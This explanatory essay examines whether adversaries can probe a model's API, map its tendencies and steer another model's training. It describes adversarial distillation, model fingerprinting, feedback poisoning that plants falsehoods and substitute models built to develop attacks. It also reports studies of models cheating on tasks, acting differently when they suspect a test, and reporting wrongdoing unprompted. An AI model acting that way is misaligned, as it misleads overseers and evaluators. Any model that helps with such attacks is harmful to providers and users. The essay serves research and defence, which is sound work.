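# Whether adversaries can probe an AI model through its API, map its tendencies and use the map to steer another model's training

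## The claim, the parties and the five premises

Companies that develop large language models sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the model, which runs on the company's own machines, and gets an answer back. The customer never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. But anyone who pays can send a great many queries.

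The answers can also serve as training material. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models, usually to get a smaller one that costs less to run. Distillation becomes adversarial when the teacher's owner has forbidden it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of adversarial distillation involving about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

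A more ambitious claim is that an adversary can probe a model through its API, map its tendencies and use the map to steer another model's training. A tendency is a regularity in a model's behaviour that can be stated as a probability. For example, a model might decline 30% of requests about drug doses, or go along with a user's false assumption one time in five. Probing means sending a planned set of queries to a deployed model, the target, to learn its tendencies. A tendency map describes many tendencies of one model, estimated from its answers. Steering means choosing training data or rewards so that a model acquires a tendency picked in advance.

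### What an API returns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The API always returns the generated text. Some APIs also return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the few most likely tokens at each step.

Probing can take far fewer calls when an API returns probabilities as well as text. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to some question with probability 0.7. Each text answer is only a yes or a no, so the person asking must repeat the question many times to estimate that probability. If the API returns probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, one call is enough.

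Providers of the leading closed models have been restricting access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares recent releases. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens per step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any. OpenAI has restricted its newer models further. In *Using GPT-6*, it tells developers to drop the request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

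Some other providers return token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. According to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek documents up to 20 token probabilities per step, though perhaps not for its reasoning models, and Alibaba documents up to five for its Qwen models. An adversary probing a leading American model works mostly from text, so it needs more queries to learn the same thing.

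Most current models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. Customers pay for these tokens but rarely see them. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting on Claude returns the raw trace. Customers can get only a summary written by a different model, and the newer Claude models leave out even that unless the customer asks for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its API also withholds the raw trace, but it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used and supplies a summary on request. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 is an exception, and its full traces circulate in public datasets.

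The inputs a customer can control also vary between APIs. Besides the prompt, they may include a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation), settings for how randomly the software draws tokens, and the history of earlier turns. Some APIs accept a prefill, where the customer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. DeepSeek supports prefill, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A prober can vary any of the available inputs and observe how the model's answers change.

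### The stages of training

Answers from one model could alter another if they were used in its training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, a model processes enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next in a text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not yet make it a good assistant. Post-training then refines it, chiefly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

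Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developer assembles prompts with good answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, it reduces the quantity

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

which is large when the model finds the answer surprising and small when the model would have written it anyway. Every token enters the sum. Nothing in the formula marks some tokens as the skill the developer wants and others as incidental, so an apology at the top of an answer counts just as the working code beneath it does.

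In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If a program can check the answers, it can supply the scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and CNAS concentrates on it. Otherwise, the scores can come from a grader, which is a model that marks another model's answers, or from people, including ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. When a grader returns only scores, the student model does not have to reproduce any of the grader's text, but it drifts towards whatever the grader rewards.

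Gains in one phase help the others. A stronger base model solves more problems during reinforcement learning, which gives it more successes to learn from, and developers can use the improved model's outputs in the next round of pre-training. CNAS calls this a flywheel and argues that a developer with access to a stronger model's outputs can make larger gains in each cycle.

### Where another model's outputs enter

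CNAS identifies four points at which outputs from a more capable model can go into a weaker model's training.

Synthetic data is the broadest of these. The developer asks the teacher to produce scenarios, tasks and worked solutions, then trains on them at whichever stage of training it chooses. Because the developer decides what to ask and how often, it has control over this data that it doesn't have over data from the internet.

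Reasoning traces are more valuable per token than final answers, and harder to get. They show how the teacher broke the problem down, which a student trained only on final answers must learn without being shown. This is one reason providers hide their traces, but adversaries still try to extract them.

Data cleaning is a less obvious case. The teacher reads material from other sources and picks out duplicates, errors and poor work. The student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, but the teacher's judgements still shape its dataset. A teacher that tended to mark down blunt answers, for example, would leave a politer dataset.

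In grading, which CNAS calls reward modelling, the teacher's scores become the student's rewards. CNAS notes that almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has converted a large codebase to another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable one. A developer therefore gains more from borrowing a strong grader when the task is harder. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes some variants. An adversary can ask the teacher to critique a student's reasoning, or to explain its grading criteria in full as well as giving a score. An adversary can also train another model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when the discriminator mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

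Developers who are not adversaries do these things too. The RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture on current practice, describes using synthetic data from other language models at every step of post-training, from writing prompts to labelling preferences and filtering. A request to grade 10,000 answers looks the same whoever sends it, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this makes detection hard.

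### The parties

*DistillGuard* (2026), a study that tests defences against distillation, describes the two main roles, *provider* and *adversary*. The provider serves a proprietary model and wants to give paying customers good service while making any student model that outsiders train on its answers as poor as possible. The adversary has access to the API, a base model to train (which need not be related to the provider's model, the teacher) and the computing power for fine-tuning. Capable base models with public weights are easy to find, so the adversary need not pre-train one.

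The adversary's strength depends on further details, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing them with a query budget *Q*, the total number of API calls; a data budget *D*, the number of distinct prompts available; and an interface profile *P*, the list of what the API accepts, alters and returns. Nothing the attacker does on its own machines counts against these budgets. The paper separates *Q* from *D* to study distillation, but the distinction suits probing just as well. If *Q* is larger than *D*, an adversary can ask the same question many times and estimate the probability of an answer. If *Q* is smaller than *D*, it must choose between covering many topics thinly and a few topics well.

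Other parties besides these two are involved. Cloud companies and resellers often sit between customer and provider, and can hide one from the other. Independent developers train on public datasets that contain a target's answers, or use the target as a grader. Ordinary users rate answers, and a provider may train on the ratings.

CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary of the United States, since its subject is national security. The wider meaning, distillation against the model owner's wishes, fits the technical question better because the mechanism works the same way in any country.

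### The claim as five premises

The claim is a chain, and it breaks if any link does:

1. Reliability: queries through the API give a tendency map that matches how the target really behaves.
2. Cost: an adversary can afford the map within the limits the provider sets on accounts and queries.
3. Usefulness: the map tells the adversary something that helps in choosing training data or rewards.
4. Effect: training on that choice changes the downstream model as intended, and the change lasts.
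5. Defences: nothing the provider does, whether altering outputs, limiting queries or detecting campaigns, breaks the chain.

The claim depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, each premise holds to a degree. A map may be accurate about refusals but poor on political opinions, and a change made through training may survive light further training but not heavy training.

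Ordinary distillation needs much less than this. As CNAS observes, a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume. A laboratory that wants coding skill can ask coding questions without estimating how the teacher tends to behave. A poster that AI Village lists for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, splits distillation into five steps, none of which is called measuring: select, seed, steer, generate and train. Even strong evidence that distillation works therefore bears mainly on the premises about cost, effect and defences, and very little on those about reliability and usefulness, which distinguish the larger claim.

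The premise that the map is useful is probably the one people most often take for granted. An adversary who wants a model that flatters its users can write flattering examples, or pay someone to write them, without knowing anything about the target. A map is worth making only if it improves on that. It might show which of the target's answers already display the wanted tendency, so that the adversary can collect them with little effort. It might also show which unwanted habits training on those answers would pass on or, where the target serves as a grader, which answers it overrates. Each of these uses is plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

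The effect of distillation presents a different difficulty, because nobody outside the laboratories can measure it at full scale. According to CNAS, finding out what distillation contributed to a particular Chinese model would require training that model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Analysts lack the base model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but that pattern would be expected whether their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or had simply invested in commercially useful ones. The firmest evidence comes from controlled experiments, mostly on much smaller models, and any conclusion about a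 frontier system has to be inferred from them.

### Copying, steering and poisoning

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish copying, steering and poisoning. Copying is training a model on a target's outputs to give it the target's abilities. Steering is directing a model's training toward a chosen tendency, which the target may or may not have. Poisoning is getting material into someone else's training data so that their model learns something they would not want. Copying and steering differ in what the trainer intends to produce, while poisoning depends on whose training is affected, so one act can be both steering and poisoning.

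Suppose a laboratory wants a better programming assistant, so it collects several hundred thousand coding answers from a target and fine-tunes its own model on them. The student's code improves, but the student also starts opening its replies with the target's favourite pleasantry and ending them with the same cautious note. This is trait transfer, because a tendency has passed from teacher to student, but it isn't steering, because nobody chose the tendency. The pleasantry was in nearly every answer, so it counted towards the sum in the fine-tuning formula each time. (Traits can also pass through data that never mentions them, which is called subliminal learning.) If the laboratory had noticed the pleasantry beforehand and kept it on purpose, that would have been steering, even though the data and the resulting student would have been identical. A resemblance between two models therefore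 isn't enough to prove that anyone intended it.

The same example may explain why a student can pick up the teacher's manner without its caution. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models keep strong coding ability while learning little of the source model's safety training, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* similarly warns that such systems can inherit capabilities without the safeguards. This is presumably because every coding answer shows the teacher's manner, but a set of ordinary coding answers contains few refusals for the student to imitate. Both organisations have a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, and neither document reports a measurement, but the mechanism is reasonable.

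Steering can be hard to distinguish from copying. For example, a laboratory probes a target model and finds that it declines many legitimate questions about computer security. The laboratory collects the target's answers on that subject, deletes every refusal, and trains its own model on the rest. The target wrote every sentence in the training set, but this is still steering because the laboratory chose the set so that its model would refuse less than the target does. A tendency map helped the laboratory find the refusals, but how much it helped is debatable, since a simple text search for the phrases that models use when they decline would also have found most of them.

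An attack can count as poisoning even if the attacker writes none of the bad data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn from user feedback. The attacker is an ordinary user who prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the statement when it appears. Each vote is a permitted use of the product, and the developer's own model writes every response. This is still poisoning, because the user is trying to make someone else's model assert falsehoods. It is also steering, because the user chose the falsehood in advance.

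### Whose model changes

How much each of the five premises matters depends a good deal on whose model the adversary wants to change. Four cases cover most of what people worry about.

| Model that changes | Who runs the training | Premises the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary's own product | The adversary | For copying: cost, effect, defences. For steering with a map: all five |
| A substitute for the target | The adversary | Reliability, cost, effect, defences |
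| A third party's model | An independent developer | All five, if someone is aiming the result |
| The target's own later version | The provider | Effect and defences in full; the others for a few prompts only |

The case in the news is an adversary training its own product. The effect premise is easier to meet here than in any other case, because the adversary picks the base model, the data and the length of training, and can try again if the first attempt disappoints. An adversary that only wants to copy a skill needs no map, so the cost premise covers only the price of the answers, and the effect premise requires only that the student model gain the skill. A company that also wants its product to have a particular slant needs all five premises to hold, and has to ask whether mapping someone else's model is the cheapest way to produce that slant.

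An adversary builds a substitute model, a student that imitates the target, to study the target's weaknesses offline. *Model Extraction*, an entry on this type of attack from the American research organisation RAND, compares such copies to "training ranges" where attackers look for vulnerabilities before they attack the original. Copies are attractive because adversaries can query them for free and without being watched. Weaknesses are also worth finding because many products run on the same few models. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, from a catalogue of attack techniques, points out that applications built on one model share its vulnerabilities.

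This case requires high fidelity. A substitute that matches the target on 95 answers in 100 can still be useless for testing attacks if the target's weaknesses lie in the other five. A map of the substitute describes the target only as well as the two models match, and it goes out of date when the provider updates the target. The substitute's tendencies don't need to survive further training, because the adversary can keep it unchanged. The usefulness premise is also unnecessary, unless the adversary uses what it learns to choose data for a third model.

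A third party's model can learn from the target without any adversary. In *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) released a public training set of problems with reasoning traces and answers, most of them from DeepSeek-R1. They verified the responses, for instance by comparing mathematical results with reference answers. If DeepSeek-R1 had a habit of expression or judgement that did not affect correctness, these checks would not remove it.

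An adversary could exploit this channel by publishing answers it had selected for some tendency, or by writing material to suit the known biases of a model that other developers use as a grader or filter. A tendency map looks most valuable in the second case, because the adversary cannot touch the training run and has to predict what the grader will let through. But an effect is also hardest to secure here, because the third party decides what to download, what to mix it with and how long to train, and may test the result. The third party's own checks also add to the provider's.

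In the last case, a later version of the target learns from feedback on the current one. Hillel and colleagues tested this with two open models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They report that a few hundred malicious interactions were enough to plant false claims, fake financial news or insecure coding habits, with no noticeable loss on a test of general knowledge. Their main experiment on invented facts used 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training data, which no user can do, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open questions. They present these figures as an upper bound.

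This kind of attack requires very little mapping. The attacker needs the model to give the unwanted answer sometimes but not always, since voting on an answer the model was certain to give teaches it nothing. The attacker therefore needs to know the model's tendency on only a handful of prompts, and creates that tendency through their wording instead of surveying how the model behaves in general. The claim depends mainly on whether the attack would have an effect. A provider with a very large user base would collect far more honest votes than the 1,800 ordinary examples in the experiment. Hillel and colleagues respond by citing a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning depends on the absolute number of bad examples, not their share of the whole. If that carries over to feedback, scale protects a provider less than one would expect. The effect would still depend on whether the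 provider trains on raw votes, how it screens them, and whether the planted tendency survives the next update. Altering what the API returns to hinder copying does not stop users from voting, so a provider worried about this attack has to examine the feedback itself.

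## What structured queries reveal about a model's tendencies

A refusal rate means little without knowing which prompts were used. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests in one large test set. But the set contained only prompts on which twelve leading models disagreed sharply, and many of those prompts put helpfulness in conflict with avoiding harm. The model would surely have complied far more often with everyday requests.

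A tendency is therefore a probability over answers, given a distribution of prompts. Let D(x) be the weight of prompt x in the set, and P(A | x) the probability that the model's answer to x belongs to some class A, such as refusals. The tendency is the weighted average over all the prompts:

Σ D(x) · P(A | x)

This number changes if the model changes, but also if the prober picks different prompts or uses a different rule for what belongs in A.

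How hard it is to make a reliable map depends on which prompts matter to the adversary. An adversary who plans to train a student model on the target's answers needs to know how the target responds to the adversary's own prompts, which can be measured directly. Mapping is harder for an adversary who wants to attack a product built on the target, because the target's behavior there depends on the product's system prompt and its users' messages, which the adversary usually can't see.

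### How many answers a measurement takes

Suppose a model refuses about half the prompts in some set, and a prober wants to know the rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. The prober draws *n* prompts at random, asks each one once and counts the refusals. If *p* is the true rate, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so the prober needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

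A rate near 50% is the worst case. Looser estimates are much cheaper, with about 385 answers enough for a margin of five points.

Rare behaviours take more queries to find. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, the chance of missing it in *n* independent answers is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 answers. One sighting proves that the behaviour exists but is very little help in estimating its rate. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, the prober would need about 96 sightings, which would take about 960,000 queries.

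A small company could afford most of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a prompt has 200 tokens and an answer 500, a query costs about 2.2 cents, so 2,400 answers cost about $52 and 30,000 cost about $650. If the model also reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the bill would be nearly five times as high. Measuring 500 tendencies to within two points each would take 1.2 million answers and cost about $26,000 without reasoning, or less if each answer helped measure several tendencies. By comparison, Anthropic's accusation against the three Chinese laboratories involved about 16 million exchanges. A provider's account limits might prevent one customer from sending so many queries.

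These figures assume that the prober has many different prompts. A prober with only 240 could collect 2,400 answers by asking each one ten times, but would learn less than from 2,400 different prompts. In the extreme case, the model always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the others, so the repeats add nothing and the margin of error is about six points, the same as for 240 answers.

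A judge also has to decide which answers show the behaviour, and a larger sample doesn't correct the judge's bias. Zhang and colleagues had three models check the same 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. A sampling error of two points hardly matters when judges can differ by more than ten. The problem is worse for rare behaviours. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers that don't show a one-in-10,000 behaviour, a sample of 30,000 answers will produce about 300 false alarms and about three real cases.

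Probers can use fewer queries by letting earlier answers guide what they ask next. Suppose the one-in-10,000 behaviour occurs only on one topic, which makes up 1% of the prompts. Within that topic, the model does it once in 100 answers, so about 300 queries give a 95% chance of seeing it. The prober still has to find the topic, but a few queries on each topic may produce answers close to the behaviour, which suggest where to look. Because the higher rate applies only within that topic, the prober must multiply it by the topic's share of all prompts to get the overall rate. Outsiders rarely know that share for real-world use.

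The target may also change while the prober is measuring it. If a provider updates the model or its filters without telling customers, the prober's results will average two systems. Repeating a fixed set of questions helps detect such changes, but only large ones. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a refusal rate has moved from 50% to 60%, a prober needs roughly 390 answers from before the change and 390 from after it.

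### Recognising a model from a few answers

Recognising a model takes far fewer queries than measuring its tendencies. Many products don't disclose which model they run on. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built a tool that identifies the model from a few characteristic answers, a method called fingerprinting. From about 50 candidate queries, they selected eight that together distinguished models even when the system prompts and settings varied. They then trained a small classifier on answers from 42 model versions, each under 75 configurations. Under configurations not used in training, the classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% with three.

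The two kinds of query that worked best were questions about the model's own identity and requests for something harmful, since models word their refusals differently. Even false answers helped to identify models. Some models named the wrong developer, usually because their makers had trained them on another company's outputs.

Ordinary queries work too, if the prober sends more of them. Pasquini and colleagues still reached 90% accuracy with sets of 30 prompts drawn at random from a public collection of everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. A provider would struggle to tell a prober who sends such prompts from any other customer.

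The 95% figure applies when the right answer is always one of 42 known models. When the researchers left a model out of the training and only added its signature to the database afterwards, accuracy fell to about 81%. Further training can evidently make a model harder still to identify. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 modified models to their parents, LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five of them and in the top three for 11.

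A fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't map its tendencies, such as how often it flatters users or refuses medical questions. But once probers know which model a product uses, they can query that model directly through the developer's API or look up what other people have measured.

### Measuring preferences with forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured something closer to a model's values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent.

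To turn the choices into a scale, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the target chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same mean, the choice is a coin toss. It becomes more predictable as the means move apart relative to the noise.

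Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so testing them all would take many queries. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs and fitted the scale to the answers. They then queried pairs whose outcomes had close estimated means and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the scale and repeated the process. This was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random. Choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number of queries needed when a model's preferences are consistent, because each answer then helps to predict others. With perfect consistency, a sorting procedure could rank all 500 outcomes in fewer than 5,000 comparisons. The largest models were fairly close to perfect consistency, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

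Forced choices can expose preferences that a direct question would miss. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the choices to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They report that the same model may deny this preference if asked outright.

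Such results might depend on how the researchers worded the question. To check, they repeated the measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, with rephrased questions and with different labels for the options. They also placed the question after long stretches of unrelated software code. The rankings remained highly correlated across all these versions. Every version still made the model choose between two options, but the researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured value a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but the map would still get almost 40% of these answers wrong.

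### Finding where models disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for tendencies by using requests that put two values in conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. The researchers added slanted versions of the requests and removed those too similar to others, which left about 300,000 scenarios.

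Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, giving at least 3.6 million answers in total. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers scored the twelve answers on this scale and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

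Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini models emotional depth. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals more often than any other model, while Claude models usually explained why they refused. For other values, such as business effectiveness, individual models differed widely, but the differences did not match which company made them.

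This method suits a prober with a limited budget, who can use disagreement between models to decide where to look without knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed the check in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other.

The answers alone do not explain why the models differ. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet did, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic runs alongside Opus to block dangerous biology. A prober sees only the refusal and cannot easily tell whether it comes from the model's training or from a filter that the provider could quickly change. In a more recent case, Anthropic describes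 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A map of Fable's refusals in those fields would therefore be a poor guide to Mythos.

### Automated audits

Single questions can miss behaviour that appears only in long conversations or when a model has tools to use. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that tests for such behaviour. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then talks to the target model as a user would, and invents documents and tools for the situation. It adapts to the target's replies and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery.

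Petri's first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic ran all the tests over a public API, so an outsider could have done the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. *AuditBench*, a 2026 study of auditing methods, used about 318 conversations per model with at most 15 turns each, or fewer than 5,000 turns in total. These audits can use far fewer than the 30,000 queries needed to catch a one-in-10,000 behaviour because the auditor creates situations in which the behaviour is likely.

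For the same reason, Petri's scores do not show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that they are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour. Rewinding complicates the count further, because one audit can then contain several versions of the same conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turns rewinding off to simplify measurement.

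Comparisons between models are more dependable, at least when the difference is large. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used Petri to compare safety-trained models with versions that had their refusals removed. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two groups almost perfectly, and ten reruns were enough for stable results. Smaller differences would presumably need more reruns. The behaviour an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the context the auditor receives at the start, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

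Audits can show which features of a situation trigger a behaviour. In one set of tests, Anthropic had models do routine work for fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report it without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. When GPT-5's instructions did not give it freedom to act, its average reporting score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Yet some models tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns may influence the models more than any consistent aim of preventing harm. Tests like these do not show which part of a model's training made it respond to these features.

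An adversary could run the same audits. *Inspect Petri*, the version that Meridian Labs develops with the UK AI Security Institute, comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds. A provider that blocked these queries would also block safety researchers. Ready-made tests lose value over time because, as Anthropic notes, they can end up in the training data of new models. An adversary can write new ones, or skip the testing and read the published scores, which already give a rough comparison of the leading models.

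### What critiques and grades give away

An adversary can also add to a map by asking the target for critiques and explanations of its grades. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the target's corrections to a chain of reasoning reveal how it structures its own reasoning, which could partly make up for its hidden reasoning traces. A full explanation of a grade can reveal how the target judges quality, finds errors and weighs factors. The Forum gives no figures for how much an adversary learns this way.

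Zhang and colleagues used three judges, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade models' answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model provided one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Their explanations revealed a difference in standards that a pass or fail alone would have hidden. But one explanation doesn't predict a judge's other grades very well. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted an answer that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer, and Zhang and colleagues found no judge that was consistently strict or lenient.

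The criteria a model states may also differ from the ones it applies, just as GPT-4o's choices about lives may differ from its stated views. A prober can check by submitting pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as length, and comparing the grades. This again means estimating a probability from many answers, so it needs samples of similar size.

### Models that suspect a test

Some models behave differently when they suspect someone is testing them. Anthropic tried to measure this in its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's suspicion to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong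 post by cheema, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, someone who maps the model's tendencies by querying it can't correct the map for the effect of suspicion.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), another LessWrong writer, peralice, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results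 very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. Still, a map of Fable 5.1 would have been a poor guide here to how often its successor cheats and whether mentioning a test changes that.

Earlier work found less cause for concern. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score on their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. Anthropic found a similar result with Petri 2.0. More realistic scenarios reduced awareness of testing in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, and most of the models tested misbehaved at about the same rate as before. But both studies predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's counted only cases where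 the model wrote that it was in a test.

Test awareness probably hinders adversaries less than it hinders safety researchers. Researchers want to know what a model would do in rare, high-stakes situations, which they have to stage. An adversary may only want to know how the target answers coding or medical questions, and an ordinary question gives the model little reason to suspect a test. A reseller that passes on real customers' queries doesn't need to stage anything. Even if the target becomes suspicious, an adversary who plans to train a student model on the answers will still have measured the behaviour that the student will be trained on.

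### Which patterns an adversary can exploit

A pattern in a model's responses can identify the model without being much use to an adversary. When Pasquini and colleagues asked Google's Gemma models about themselves, the models declined to reveal anything that might compromise their "internal architecture", a reply that no other model gave. Identification becomes useful when the adversary can learn about the model's weaknesses some other way. In a simulated attack, the researchers identified the model behind an application from eight queries, prepared a malicious input on their own copy of that model, and used it successfully against the application. They could run their own copy because the model's weights were public. For a closed model, the adversary would have to work through the developer's API or build a substitute.

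For someone training another model, a pattern is exploitable if knowing it would change which answers they collect or discard, or what they write for a grader. The pattern must also last long enough to use and be new to them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow more capable, and they suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. This suggests that many preferences would not be new to an adversary, who gains little by measuring preferences their own model already shares.

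Differences between models are more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that some larger models refused a request for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, while smaller models answered it. These types are a normal part of the programming language, and the larger models apparently refused because of the word. A developer who planned to train on a larger model's coding answers would want to know about such refusals. At the prices above, 385 test queries on a topic would cost less than $10 with reasoning turned off and give the refusal rate to within five percentage points. The developer could also collect the answers and look through them, so in this case the map mostly saves money.

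An adversary can learn more from how a model grades answers than from the answers it writes, which may not show its grading biases. To get material past another developer's filter, the adversary can submit many variations to the model the filter uses and see which ones score well. If the developer uses similar grading instructions, those results should help predict what the filter will accept.

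## What a model trained on another's answers inherits

A map of the target's tendencies helps someone training another model only if they can predict which tendencies the student will pick up. The simplest case is open inheritance, where the training answers display the trait and the student learns to reproduce it, as when a student trained on coding answers picks up the teacher's favourite pleasantry. (Hidden transfer, where the answers never mention the trait, works differently.)

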